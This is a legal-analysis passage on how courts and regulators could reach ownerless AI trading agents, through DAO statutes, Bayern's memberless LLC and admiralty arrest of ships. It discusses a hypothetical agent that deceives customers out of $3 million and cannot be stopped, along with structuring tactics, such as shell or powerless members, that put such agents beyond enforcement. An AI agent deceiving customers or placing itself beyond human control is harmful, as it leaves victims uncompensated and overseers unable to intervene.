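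The example agent has no members, so the argument fails at its fourth premise. The launcher is the only person who might count as a member, and one person is not a group. The agent can't be the second member because it isn't a person. Its customers aren't members because they buy trades from it and have no say in how it operates. The hosting company, the stablecoin issuer and the developer of the open-weight model aren't members because each deals with the agent, or its software, for its own purposes.

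Orrick's reasoning does not support recognizing a group merely because the customers have lost $3.0 million and someone ought to be responsible. He pointed to the people who held the keys to reject the claim that the CFTC was suing a technology. Nobody is known to hold the example agent's key, so that objection would succeed here. The CFTC could still sue the unknown launcher, because the act's definition of "person" also covers individuals, but it would again have to find out who that is.

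Now suppose the launcher had also given the agent a governance token. 200 addresses hold the token, and 25 of them have voted. The votes can change the agent's trading instructions and pause its sales, but its private key is still sealed. All four premises now hold for the 25 voters, if at least two different people control those addresses. One person can easily create 25 addresses and vote with each, so the claimant would need evidence that more than one person voted, such as separate funding sources or conversations on a forum.

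Whether the other 175 holders belong to the group depends on whether a court follows Orrick's broad reading. If the token is a meme coin that people trade for profit, those holders have a good argument against that reading. The fourth premise may fail even for the voters if their votes don't control anything important. Ooki DAO's token holders could pause trading and move money. If holders of the agent's token could choose only its name and profile picture, it would be hard to say that they governed the business that caused the losses. The members of the Tornado Cash DAO had similarly little control over its pools.

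| | Example agent | Variant with voting token holders |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the claimant name? | There is no group to name | The token holders as a group, under the agent's name |
| How does the court give notice? | Customer chat and blockchain messages, which may reach no person | The token holders' forum, and personal service on any holder whom the claimant can identify |
| Which holdings does the judgment reach? | None | The stablecoin and the custodial balance, if they belong to the group |
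| Does the agent stop? | No | Yes, if the holders vote to pause it or its host shuts it down |
| Do the customers get their money? | No | Up to $1.5 million from those holdings, and possibly more from individual partners |

The ether remains out of reach in the variant unless the holders can also vote to install new code. If they can, a court could order the holders it has identified to vote for code that sends the ether to a court officer, but this would work only if those holders had enough votes. An order to the anonymous majority would probably go unanswered, as the CFTC's lawsuit did.

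Partnership liability could cover the shortfall. If an investment firm held 5 percent of the tokens and took an active part in running the agent for profit, it might be liable for the whole $1.5 million that the customers had not recovered. The firm could then try to collect the other partners' shares, but it would have to pay to find them. A launcher who wants the agent to be hard to sue would therefore do better to have no token holders.

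### The CFTC's questions about agents in 2026

The CFTC has since begun to consider AI agents directly, and its chairman, Michael Selig, is interested in what they could do for financial markets. *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reported in May that the agency might write rules on how exchanges and other regulated businesses use AI. According to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, Selig wants guardrails for software that trades or gives financial advice that don't stifle innovation. Such rules apply most easily to businesses that the CFTC already supervises.

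In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public discussions called the Frontier Forum. The first, on October 28, was on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance." According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the second of its two sessions was about whether and how the agency's rules should apply when autonomous agents make transactions for market participants. The agenda did not propose any rules.

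CFTC Chair Selig illustrated the problem with a refrigerator that stakes ether and spends the rewards on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what the agent did, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He observed that current rules assume the CFTC can identify each market participant and its role. An agent that holds assets and trades for someone else makes both harder to determine.

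Selig also said that agents might give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that large institutions already have, but that agents built on similar AI models could all buy or sell at once, and their speed could make it harder for the CFTC to monitor trading. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he asked the industry for advice on how to respond.

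Selig's question about the customer behind the trades, however, assumes that there is one, as there is with his refrigerator, whose owner bought it and eats the groceries. For an agent that trades on nobody's behalf, the CFTC would need to ask who launched it, who can stop it and who can move its money. Ooki DAO's token holders could at least have answered the last two questions.

The CFTC may write broader crypto rules before it deals with agents. According to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), Selig said in August that he would direct his staff to propose crypto market rules under the agency's existing powers if the CLARITY Act did not advance. Congress did not pass the bill before the November midterm elections, and by October he was going ahead with his plan, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.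 New rules could clarify which crypto businesses must register, but the Commodity Exchange Act would still bind only persons.

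## DAO LLC statutes and suing a registered entity

The CFTC had to serve Ooki DAO through a chat box and then show that its token holders were a group a court could recognize. A claimant can skip both steps if the DAO has registered as a company. Several US states and the Marshall Islands let a DAO register as a limited liability company, known as a DAO LLC. The company has its own legal identity, and its owners, called members, can normally lose only what they put in. Registration is voluntary. Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon count about 50,000 DAOs with more than $30 billion in assets and describe them as largely unregulated in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge*.

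### What an enforcer gains from registration

A claimant can sue an LLC under the LLC's own name without proving who its members are. The company must keep a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for it. Delivering papers to the agent normally counts as notifying the company, even if nobody at the company reads them, and a company that doesn't answer can lose by default.

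Registration can also settle who owns the assets, because an LLC can hold title to ether and software cannot. If the launcher of an AI agent transfers its crypto to a company, customers who can trace their own money into that crypto are repaid first, and the company's other creditors can collect from the rest. If the launcher registers a company but doesn't transfer the crypto to it, customers can sue the company, but it will have nothing to pay them with.

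A court can dissolve an LLC. Someone then winds up the company by collecting its property, paying its debts and distributing anything left over. If no one is suitable, the court can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company's property and business. A custodian that took instructions from the company then has to take them from the receiver.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Formation, Articles of Organization and Other Filings* lets a judge step in when someone does not sign a company record they are supposed to sign. The judge can order the person to sign it, or order the secretary of state, who keeps the register, to file it unsigned, but a blockchain has no official who could accept an unsigned transfer of ether.

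### Wyoming's DAO supplement

Wyoming added a chapter on DAOs to its LLC law in 2021. The original text of the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* let founders choose whether members or an algorithm, meaning a smart contract, would manage the company. The state accepted an algorithmically managed DAO only if people could update its smart contracts. If the code conflicted with the articles of organization, which founders file with the state, the code prevailed on most points.

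The legislature changed its approach a year later. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) made four changes that matter for an ownerless agent:

- Members must manage the company, either alone or together with smart contracts. Code can no longer be the only manager.
- Every smart contract that a DAO LLC uses must be capable of being updated.
- The company dissolves if it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person, meaning a human being, or if all its members have withdrawn.
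- Any "interested party" can ask a court to dissolve the company, and the court must do so if it finds that one of the listed events has occurred.

Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109* (2026) still had this wording for the management rule, and its *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* (2026) contains the rule on human control.

The requirement of human control is the rule most directly aimed at ownerless agents, but it may be hard to prove that a company has broken it. If the launcher has died and nobody else can direct the agent, the company should dissolve. But a launcher who is only hiding may still have control. Customers who cannot find the launcher would have to persuade a judge that no human controls the company without knowing whether that is true. They may do better to argue that the company no longer has a lawful purpose, which is another ground for dissolution.

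The statute requires smart contracts to be upgradeable but does not specify who must be able to update them. A contract that only the AI agent can update seems to satisfy the wording, although a court would have no one to order to update it. The rule also covers only smart contracts, not an AI model on a rented computer or a private key in protected hardware.

The articles must include a public identifier for any smart contract that directly manages or operates the DAO. Founders who leave it out have 30 days to supply it before the secretary of state dissolves the company. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) defines the identifier as a public address for the contract, which can be a web link or a blockchain address. An investigator can use it to look up the contract's transactions. The example agent keeps its ether at an ordinary address with no code, so the identifier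 requirement would not reveal that address.

A DAO LLC dissolves if it has "failed to approve any proposals or take any actions" for one year. This rule would cover an abandoned treasury. But if token holders stopped voting while an agent kept trading for the company, a court could well treat the trades as actions, and the one-year period would not start while the trading continued.

The 2022 act also sets default membership rules for DAOs that have none of their own. Anyone who buys a token with voting or economic rights becomes a member, and anyone who sells all their tokens stops being one. A company with a widely traded token is therefore unlikely to run out of members, even if none of them knows how to stop the agent.

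### The other DAO statutes

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) created a second form of registration for groups that don't want to be companies. An association must have at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. It can run a profitable business but must use the profits for that purpose and cannot pay dividends. It is a legal entity separate from its members, so claimants can sue it in its own name, and the members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members.

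The act is less helpful to an enforcer than the DAO LLC statute. An association may appoint an agent to receive legal papers but doesn't have to. Without an agent, a claimant can serve an administrator, if there is one, or any member. The association need not keep a list of members, so the claimant may have only their blockchain addresses. Its smart contracts may also be unchangeable, which the DAO LLC statute forbids.

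Someone launching an ownerless agent could try to meet the 100-member minimum with shell companies, because the act's definition of "person" includes corporations and other legal entities. If membership drops below 100, the association converts to an ordinary nonprofit association or, if it does not qualify as one, may be dissolved. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), effective July 1, 2026, keeps the minimum and mostly tidies the wording.

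Vermont's 2018 statute is the oldest of the group. Under it, an LLC that relies on blockchain technology for a material part of its business may also use that technology for some or all of its governance. The company's operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, must explain how members vote and how the company will respond to a security breach. Tennessee's 2022 statute is close to Wyoming's original version and still allows a smart contract to be the manager.

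Utah's Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Act, passed in 2023, regulates the technology more closely. It requires a DAO to make its code open source and give the public a way to contact it. If a DAO refuses to pay a judgment, members who voted against paying can be liable in proportion to their voting rights. A member with 2 percent of the votes who voted against paying a $3 million judgment could owe $60,000. This gives members a reason to vote for payment, but it has no effect on an agent that decides without a vote.

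The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO statute in 2022. A DAO LLC there needs a local registered agent and must identify anyone who holds about a quarter or more of the voting rights. A launcher could appear to stay below that threshold by spreading the tokens over enough addresses.

| Statute | Who must be behind the DAO | Who receives legal papers | What role code can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | At least one member, and a human in control | A registered agent | Managing together with members, if people or software can update it |
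| Wyoming nonprofit association | At least 100 members | An appointed agent, an administrator or a member | Some or all of the governance, with unchangeable code allowed |
| Tennessee | Members, as in other LLCs | A registered agent | Sole manager, if the founders choose |
| Utah | Members with voting rights | A registered agent | Votes and operations, if the code is open source |
| Vermont | Members, as in other LLCs | A registered agent | Some or all of the governance |
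| Marshall Islands | Members, with large holders identified | A local registered agent | Part of the company's governance |

None of these statutes requires a DAO to give a court officer a copy of its private keys.

### Bayern's company without members

Founders do not need a DAO statute to put software in charge of a company. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that ordinary LLC law already allows a company to operate with no members at all. The method has four steps, which Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out as follows:

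1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder gives the LLC an operating agreement under which it acts as a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

If the fourth step works, the software can in effect own property, make contracts and hire a lawyer, because the company can do these things and the software makes the company's decisions. Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood may not prevent this, since the company is the legal person.

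The first three steps are fairly conventional. For the fourth, Bayern relies on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted. Section 701(a)(3) dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, which would normally defeat the plan. But an operating agreement can change many of the act's rules. Section 110(c) lists the ones it cannot change, including a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company because of fraud or illegality. The 90-day rule isn't on the list, so Bayern concludes that the operating agreement can allow the company to continue without members indefinitely.

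Bayern concedes that the omission may have been an oversight. But the official comment on the 2013 version of the act supports this reading. It describes the grounds for dissolution, except dissolution by a court or state agency, as default rules, which apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes the fourth step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that under the same statute an LLC can survive for a time without members in some situations. Virginia allows founders to create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

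These examples answer the argument from definitions, but they don't show that legislatures meant to allow permanently ownerless businesses. Bayern acknowledges that lawyers usually create memberless companies so that an owner can join later. A judge could accept that practice and still refuse to let software run a memberless company forever.

Scherer's broader objection is that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern answers with the example of a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours learn that a robot lives there. Dissolving the company would not obviously help anyone, and it is unclear what right the neighbours would have to ask for it. This is a good reason to leave a harmless company alone, but the example agent's customers have lost $3.0 million. A judge would have a much stronger reason to look for grounds to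 dissolve a company that had sold them unlawful trades.

Bayern also describes ways to get a similar result if a company must have members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can change the software's instructions. If 20 of them promise in advance always to vote no, at most 980 can agree, which is too few to change the instructions. A dishonest founder could also invent a member, since operating agreements are usually private.

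Bayern (2019) asked on a University of Oxford law blog whether a company with thousands of powerless members really differs from one with no members. For an enforcer, it differs at least in that members can receive court papers and answer questions, even if the operating agreement prevents them from stopping the software. A court might also order them all to vote for a change, if it could find them.

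### Whether dissolution rules defeat the plan

Wyoming's 2022 amendments would defeat most versions of this plan if the company registered as a DAO LLC. If the founder left and nobody replaced them, the company could be dissolved both because all its members had withdrawn and because no human controlled it. Two companies that owned each other would still have members, but they could be dissolved because no human would control either. A company with 1,000 powerless members is a harder case, because the statute requires at least one person to have control and does not specify whether a group that can never agree has it.

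The amendments also let an interested party file a petition, which answers Bayern's question about who could sue. If the company owes customers money, they have a strong claim to count as interested parties.

But a founder can easily avoid these rules. The supplement does not change the law for LLCs that choose not to become DAOs, so a founder could put software in charge of an ordinary Wyoming LLC. The founder could also form the company in another state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts use the law of the state where a company was formed to decide questions about its internal governance. Bayern therefore argues that the plan needs only one permissive state. Other states could still enforce their own fraud and consumer protection laws against the company, but they would normally defer to the state that created it on whether it needs members.

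Even a successful petition doesn't end a company immediately. Bayern points out that winding up can take years and that nonmembers may carry it out, so an algorithm might still run the company after dissolution. A petitioner should therefore also ask the court to appoint a receiver. Otherwise the software that caused the losses might control which debts get paid.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that software can control a company and considers this dangerous. LoPucki calls a legal entity with no human controller an algorithmic entity. The company gives the software an identity it can use to do business, build up wealth and hide that it is software. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because they are harder to catch and impossible to punish.

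LoPucki identifies four features of company law that make them difficult to prevent:

- Most types of company, in most countries, can lawfully be under the sole control of an algorithm.
- A company can move quickly to a different legal system.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register.
- States compete for registrations, which discourages any one of them from imposing strict rules.

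Wyoming has tightened its DAO statute since 2021 even though it wanted to attract DAOs, which is some evidence against the last point. But the new rules apply only to founders who choose that statute, so LoPucki's second point is still persuasive.

It is less clear that a company would make a criminal agent more dangerous. An agent can sell stolen data for crypto without a company, and registering one would give investigators a name and a registered agent to start with. LoPucki answers that the agent could hide behind several layers of anonymous companies. Such companies would be most useful to an agent that wanted a bank account, an office lease or employees, since banks, landlords and workers usually expect to deal with a legal person. The example agent rents its computers and takes payment in crypto, so a company would add little to what it can already do.

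Bayern (2014) sees the same legal identity as a benefit. A state could let software run a company if the company pays an annual fee, accepts legal papers electronically and satisfies any judgment against it. This would make the agent easier to sue if its launcher cooperates. A launcher planning a fraud would have a strong incentive not to register, which is LoPucki's concern. Arbel (2026) and two co-authors instead propose a corporation that humans own and AI systems run.

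### Beneficial ownership reporting after March 2025

Congress tried to deal with anonymous companies in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, starting in January 2024. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The database was for the government and certain financial institutions, so customers could not have searched it, but an investigator could have used it to find the person behind a DAO LLC.

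In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. Companies formed abroad must still report if they register to do business in a US state, but they don't have to name beneficial owners who are US persons.

A Wyoming DAO LLC therefore reports nothing to FinCEN. A Marshall Islands DAO LLC has to report only if it registers with a state, and Wyoming's supplement bars the secretary of state from authorizing foreign DAOs. An offshore company that sells to Americans over the internet may never register in any state. An investigator trying to learn who formed a DAO LLC has to look elsewhere, such as in the registered agent's records or at the account that paid the filing fee.

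The old rule would not have caught everyone, because a launcher willing to defraud customers might also have named a false owner. But a false report was itself an offence, and a false name can still be a lead if the person who used it left an email address or a copy of an identity document.

### The SEC and American CryptoFed DAO

The SEC's dealings with American CryptoFed DAO show how a regulator can treat a registered DAO. The company registered in Wyoming in July 2021, days after the DAO supplement took effect, and described itself as the first legally recognized DAO in the United States. In September it asked the SEC to register two tokens, Ducat and Locke. Ducat was meant to be a stable currency for everyday payments, and holders of Locke would govern the system.

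In November 2021 the SEC began a proceeding to decide whether to block the registration. It alleged that the company's filing lacked audited financial statements and other required information about the business. It also considered the filing misleading, because the company was registering the tokens as securities while claiming that they were not. A year later the SEC began a second proceeding over a related filing, in which the company sought permission to distribute the tokens.

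The SEC's case against American CryptoFed raised none of the difficulties the CFTC had with Ooki DAO. American CryptoFed had a legal name, an address and executives who signed its filings. It defended itself, and no one had to argue about whether its token holders were an association.

But the company had approached the regulator voluntarily, and the dispute was about what it had disclosed. Such proceedings can prevent or suspend a registration, but they cannot make a company pay compensation or hand over crypto. The case is good evidence that a regulator can treat a registered DAO like any other company, but it does not show whether a court could empty a DAO's wallet if the software controlling it blocked the transfer.

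### If the example agent had registered

The example agent never registered, so its customers cannot use any of these statutes. There is no company to sue or dissolve, and no registered agent to serve. Forming a company on the agent's behalf would not help the customers, because the new company would not own the agent's assets.

Suppose instead that the launcher had registered a Wyoming DAO LLC under a false name, transferred all the AI agent's holdings to it and disappeared. The customers could sue the company and serve its registered agent. If nobody appeared, the court could enter a default judgment for $3.0 million and appoint a receiver. The customers could also ask for dissolution on the ground that the company had no lawful purpose or no human in control.

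The receiver could tell the trading service to pay over the $0.3 million in the company's account. The stablecoin issuer could freeze the $1.2 million at the agent's address, and the receiver would have a strong argument that the company owned those coins and was entitled to their value. Together the two sums would give the customers up to half of what they lost, before costs.

A court might have reached the same $1.5 million without a registered company. Registration would simplify the case, since the court would know whom to name and who owned the assets, but it would not let the court reach any more money.

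The receiver would have legal authority over the $1.5 million in ether but no way to move it. The private key would still be in the protected hardware, and dissolving the company would not release it. A court could hold a company officer in contempt for refusing to hand over a key, but no officer has this one. If the company had kept the right to approve updates to the agent's code, the receiver would take over that right and could try to use it to move the ether.

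Dissolution would not stop the agent either, because its software does not depend on the company's registration in Wyoming. The receiver could try to close the company's account with the hosting provider, and would have a better chance than an outsider because the company would be the provider's customer. But the receiver would first have to make sure that a shutdown would not destroy the only copy of the key.

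Registration could also leave the customers with fewer people to sue. If several token holders had run the agent for profit without registering, they might have been personally liable as partners, whereas members of an LLC normally are not. The launcher would get less protection because, as Bayern notes, an LLC does not shield people from liability for their own wrongful acts.

Bayern recognizes that this gives a selfish developer little reason to register, and suggests that future statutes could treat harm by the software as the company's wrong and not the developer's. More developers might then register, but customers would lose their claim against the developer, who might be able to pay. That could be a bad trade if the agent's key is sealed, because customers would instead have a claim against a company whose ether nobody can move.

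## The arrest of ships and proceedings against a thing

A DAO LLC statute gives claimants a legal person to sue. Admiralty law, which governs shipping, lets them proceed against a ship when they can't reach any person. A court officer arrests the ship by seizing it under a warrant, and the court can sell it to pay the claimants even if the owner never appears. Shipowners are often foreign or hard to identify, and some disappear when they owe more than the ship is worth. Courts therefore have long experience with a problem much like the one the example agent poses.

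Arrest depends on four premises:

- A thing can answer for a loss even if its owner was not at fault.
- Custody of the thing gives the court power over it.
- Seizing the thing tells its owner about the case.
- A court sale gives the buyer clear title.

All four usually hold for a ship. An AI agent has no single part that corresponds to a ship, so a claimant would have to test them separately on the agent's tokens, its private key, the machine it runs on and its model files.

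### How a US court arrests a ship

Federal courts start these cases under the U.S. Code's *Rule C. In Rem Actions*. The U.S. Code's *Rule E. Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* covers custody, release and sale. Suppose a ship worth $3 million hits a pier and causes $2 million of damage. The case would proceed as follows:

1. The pier's owner files a verified complaint, which is one that somebody swears is true. It must describe the ship and state that the ship is in the court's district or will be there while the case is pending.
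2. A judge reviews the complaint and, if the conditions for an in rem case appear to exist, orders the clerk to issue an arrest warrant. In an emergency the clerk can issue the warrant without this review, but the claimant may later have to prove that there was an emergency.
3. A marshal posts the complaint and warrant on the ship. The U.S. Marshals Service notes that its officers can do this only within the court's district, apart from an exception for two neighbouring districts in New York.
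4. The marshal takes possession of the ship and can ask customs officials not to let it leave. The claimant may have to pay a deposit towards the cost of keeping it.
5. If nobody has obtained the ship's release after 14 days, the claimant must publish a notice in a local newspaper.
6. Anyone who claims to own the ship has 14 days from the arrest to file a sworn statement of their interest, unless the court allows longer, and another 21 days to answer the complaint. They can also demand a prompt hearing, at which the claimant has to justify the arrest.
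7. The owner can get the ship back by providing a bond or other security.
8. If no one does, the court can have the ship sold and hold the money until it decides who should receive it.

Most owners want to provide security because a ship in custody earns nothing. If the two sides can't agree on an amount, the court sets one that covers the claim, interest and costs. The amount cannot exceed twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is smaller, so the limit in the pier case is $3 million. Once security is given, the claimant seeks payment from it instead of from the ship. In *The Palmyra* (1827), the U.S. Supreme Court described such security as "a mere substitute for the thing itself".

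A court can order an arrested ship sold before judgment if the ship may deteriorate in custody, if keeping it costs too much, or if its release has taken unreasonably long. A federal court set out these grounds in a case about a fishing boat, *Machias Savings Bank v. F/V Rich* (2024). According to Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the bank that lent money against the ship or the largest single creditor usually asks for the sale.

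The buyer at a court sale gets better title than an ordinary seller could give. Under the U.S. Code's *Court sales to enforce preferred mortgage liens and maritime liens*, the sale moves every existing claim from the ship to the sale money. Lawyers call this title "good against the world" because the sale binds even people who never heard about the case.

### The maritime lien and the order of payment

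Under Rule C, a private claimant can arrest a ship only to enforce a maritime lien or when a federal statute provides for a proceeding in rem. A maritime lien arises as soon as a ship causes certain kinds of loss or certain kinds of debt are incurred for it. The lien doesn't have to be registered, and it stays on the ship when ownership changes. If the ship in the example is sold a week after the accident, the pier's owner can still arrest it, even if the buyer didn't know about the accident.

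Under the U.S. Code's *Commercial Instruments and Maritime Liens*, liens for crew wages, for damage from a maritime tort such as a collision, and for salvage (the reward for rescuing a ship in danger) rank ahead of a mortgage on the ship. Businesses that provide "necessaries", such as repairs and supplies, also have a lien, but it ranks below the mortgage unless it arose before the lender filed the mortgage.

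Suppose a court sells an American ship for $10 million:

| Order of payment | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Court and custody costs | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Crew wages and collision damage | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Mortgage | $6.0 million | $4.3 million |
| Fuel supplied after the lender filed the mortgage | $0.5 million | Nothing |

If the ship were foreign and had taken on the fuel in the United States, the fuel supplier would normally be paid before the lender, who would then get $3.8 million.

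### Whether the ship or its owner is liable

Courts disagree about who the defendant is in an in rem case. US courts follow the personification theory, which treats the ship itself as the wrongdoer and makes it liable separately from its owner. English courts now follow the procedural theory, under which the owner is the real defendant and the arrest is a way to make the owner come to court and provide security.

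The personification theory developed partly in piracy cases. In 1822 a US Navy ship captured the *Palmyra*, an armed brig sailing under a claimed Spanish commission to attack enemy shipping. The brig's lawyer argued that the government could not take a ship for piracy until it had convicted the crew. Justice Joseph Story rejected this in 1827 and wrote that "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the brig's release to its owners.

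In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), a ship's captain had attacked other ships without the owners' knowledge. The Supreme Court held that the government could keep the ship even though the owners were innocent. Justice Story reasoned that taking it might be the only adequate way to suppress the wrong or compensate the victims. But the Court gave the owners back their cargo, which was not involved in the attacks.

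Both were government forfeiture cases. In *The China*, from the December 1868 term, the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a private claim. New York law required foreign ships to take a licensed local pilot. In July 1863 the British steamship *China* was leaving New York under such a pilot when it struck and sank the brig *Kentucky*. The collision was entirely the pilot's fault, and the *China*'s owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of someone the law had forced on them. The Court held the ship liable anyway. It based that liability on maritime law, which put a lien on the ship "in whosesoever hands it might be", and not on the rules that make employers liable for their employees.

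The U.S. Code's *Title 46, Subtitle III* (2023) still makes "the owner and master of a vessel, and the vessel" liable for injuries to passengers.

In *The China* the Court noted that English law already differed, since in England a ship was not liable if its owner was not. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, explains that England once had its own practical reason to treat a ship as a defendant. The common law courts issued writs to stop the rival Admiralty Court from hearing cases against people, but those writs did not cover cases against ships, so naming the ship as the defendant helped the Admiralty Court keep its cases.

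The House of Lords abandoned the idea that the ship itself is the defendant in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* in 1997. The Indian government had won a case in India against a shipowner over a small part of a munitions cargo. It then brought an in rem claim in England over the rest of the cargo. English law did not allow a second case between the same parties on the same claim, so the government argued that the ship was a different party from its owner. Lord Steyn disagreed, because in reality "an action in rem is an action against the owner of the ship".

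Cremean thinks this is a mistake. He traces the English rule to a remark by Lord Watson in an 1893 case that was much broader than the case required, and notes that courts soon had to make exceptions. A ship remains liable for a collision after an innocent buyer acquires it. It may also be liable when the person at fault possessed it with the owner's permission, as a charterer does. In Australia, Justice Allsop criticized Lord Steyn's reasoning in 2006 and held that an action in rem begins as an action against the ship.

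For an ownerless agent, the choice between the procedural and personification theories matters mainly when the person who launched it isn't liable. An English claimant can sue "the owners" of a ship without knowing their names, so not knowing who launched the agent would not defeat the procedural theory. The theory would fail if the launcher weren't liable, as with the careful launcher whose weather-forecasting agent unexpectedly began to sell leveraged trades. Only the personification theory would help that agent's customers.

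Even the personification theory would have to be extended beyond *The China*, where a human pilot was at fault, because with an AI agent there may be no careless person. The closest maritime precedent is unseaworthiness. A US ship can be liable to an injured crew member for a defect, such as a rotten ladder, even if nobody was negligent. A court could treat an agent's tendency to deceive customers as such a defect, but this would be new.

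### Holmes and the deodand

Some writers trace the idea of a guilty object to the deodand. Under this rule of medieval English law, an object that caused a person's death, such as a cart or a horse, was forfeit to the Crown. Usually a jury valued the object and the owner paid that amount instead. Parliament abolished the deodand in 1846, after juries had begun to impose large sums on railway companies for fatal accidents.

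In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that such rules began as revenge against the object and survived because people found better reasons for them. He thought courts blamed ships partly because a ship is "the most living of inanimate things". He also gave a practical reason to keep the rule. A foreign owner may be out of reach, so victims can seize the ship at home more easily than they can seek a remedy in a foreign court.

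Holmes's practical reason for proceeding against a ship also applies to AI agents, but the older reason, revenge, should carry no weight. People readily attribute intentions to software that talks, so a judge might find it natural to punish an agent by destroying it. That would satisfy an urge for revenge but would not compensate the customers.

### When the owner has disappeared

A shipowner who runs out of money sometimes abandons a ship in port with the crew still on board. The crew can have the ship arrested for their unpaid wages, and the court sells it if nobody provides security. An appeals decision on Justia, a legal database, describes a ship's master who, after an arrest, spent $300 of his own money on food for the crew and $364.20 on flights for some of them. He also travelled to New York to ask the owners for funds. The court upheld an order to repay him for the food and flights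 before any other claim.

Little of the sale money may be left after custody costs. In *Faneuil Advisors Inc v. O/S Sea Hawk*, the auction of an arrested boat in 1994 left $32,537.20 after those costs. The mortgage holder was owed $177,676, and a salvage company was claiming more than $30,000 from the same money. Ether costs almost nothing to store, so a court that managed to take custody of the example agent's ether could spend longer looking for its owner than it could with a ship.

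Courts don't rely on the seizure alone to inform an owner. In *Machias*, the bank emailed the notice of arrest after nobody signed for the certified letter. But when an owner is missing, the arrest itself is often a better way to inform them than a newspaper notice.

A buyer also needs other countries to respect the sale. Otherwise an old creditor could arrest the ship again at its next port, or the ship's former registry could refuse to deregister it. To prevent this, the United Nations adopted the Beijing Convention on the judicial sale of ships in December 2022. The court that sells a ship issues a certificate, and the other member countries must recognize the buyer's clean title unless doing so would be manifestly contrary to their public policy. The ship must be in the country whose court sells it, and the owner, the registry and known creditors must receive notice. The convention needed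 only three ratifications and came into force in February 2026.

It applies only to ships on a public register. No register of AI agents exists, although a legislature could create one. A foreign country has no duty to recognize a US court's sale of an agent's assets. This may not matter much for ether, because a buyer who has received it at their own address needs nothing from a foreign registry.

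### What courts will accept as a ship

An Australian case about an underwater robot suggests that a court would not treat an AI agent as a kind of ship. Carey's *Can a Remotely-Operated Underwater Vehicle (ROV) Be Arrested?* describes *The Seaeye Leopard*, which involved a robot used to survey and repair undersea pipelines. A larger vessel lowered the robot into the water, and a pilot on that vessel steered it through a tether. A claimant arrested the robot, but the Federal Court held that it was not a ship under Australia's Admiralty Act and set the arrest aside.

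The US Supreme Court has also refused to widen the category. A Florida city arrested Fane Lozman's floating home over unpaid fees, bought it at the court's auction and destroyed it. In 2013 the Court held that the home was not a vessel, because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things over water. The city therefore had no right to use admiralty law against it.

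The underwater robot moved through the sea and did maritime work, and the floating home was at least on the water. An agent that sells crypto trades from a data centre is much harder to classify as a ship. Its customers' losses are not maritime either, so the customers have no maritime lien to enforce. Congress would have to pass a statute to allow a proceeding against the agent itself. Rule C already covers proceedings created by federal statute that are "analogous" to maritime ones.

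### Proposals to bring in rem cases against AI

Loy (2022), in *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent “Robot Lawyers”*, proposes a similar approach to future software that would do legal work without a human lawyer's supervision. Loy believes that a client who received disastrous advice from such software might have no claim against its developer or the company that offered the service, so courts should be able to proceed against the software itself.

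Loy builds on a 2019 article about robot surgeons, in which Dana Koerner suggested that an injured patient could put a lien on the robot and have it arrested. Both rely on *The China*. Loy attributes to the Supreme Court a phrase about giving the victim "the security of redress", but the *Kentucky*'s lawyer used it in his argument, and the Court accepted his conclusion.

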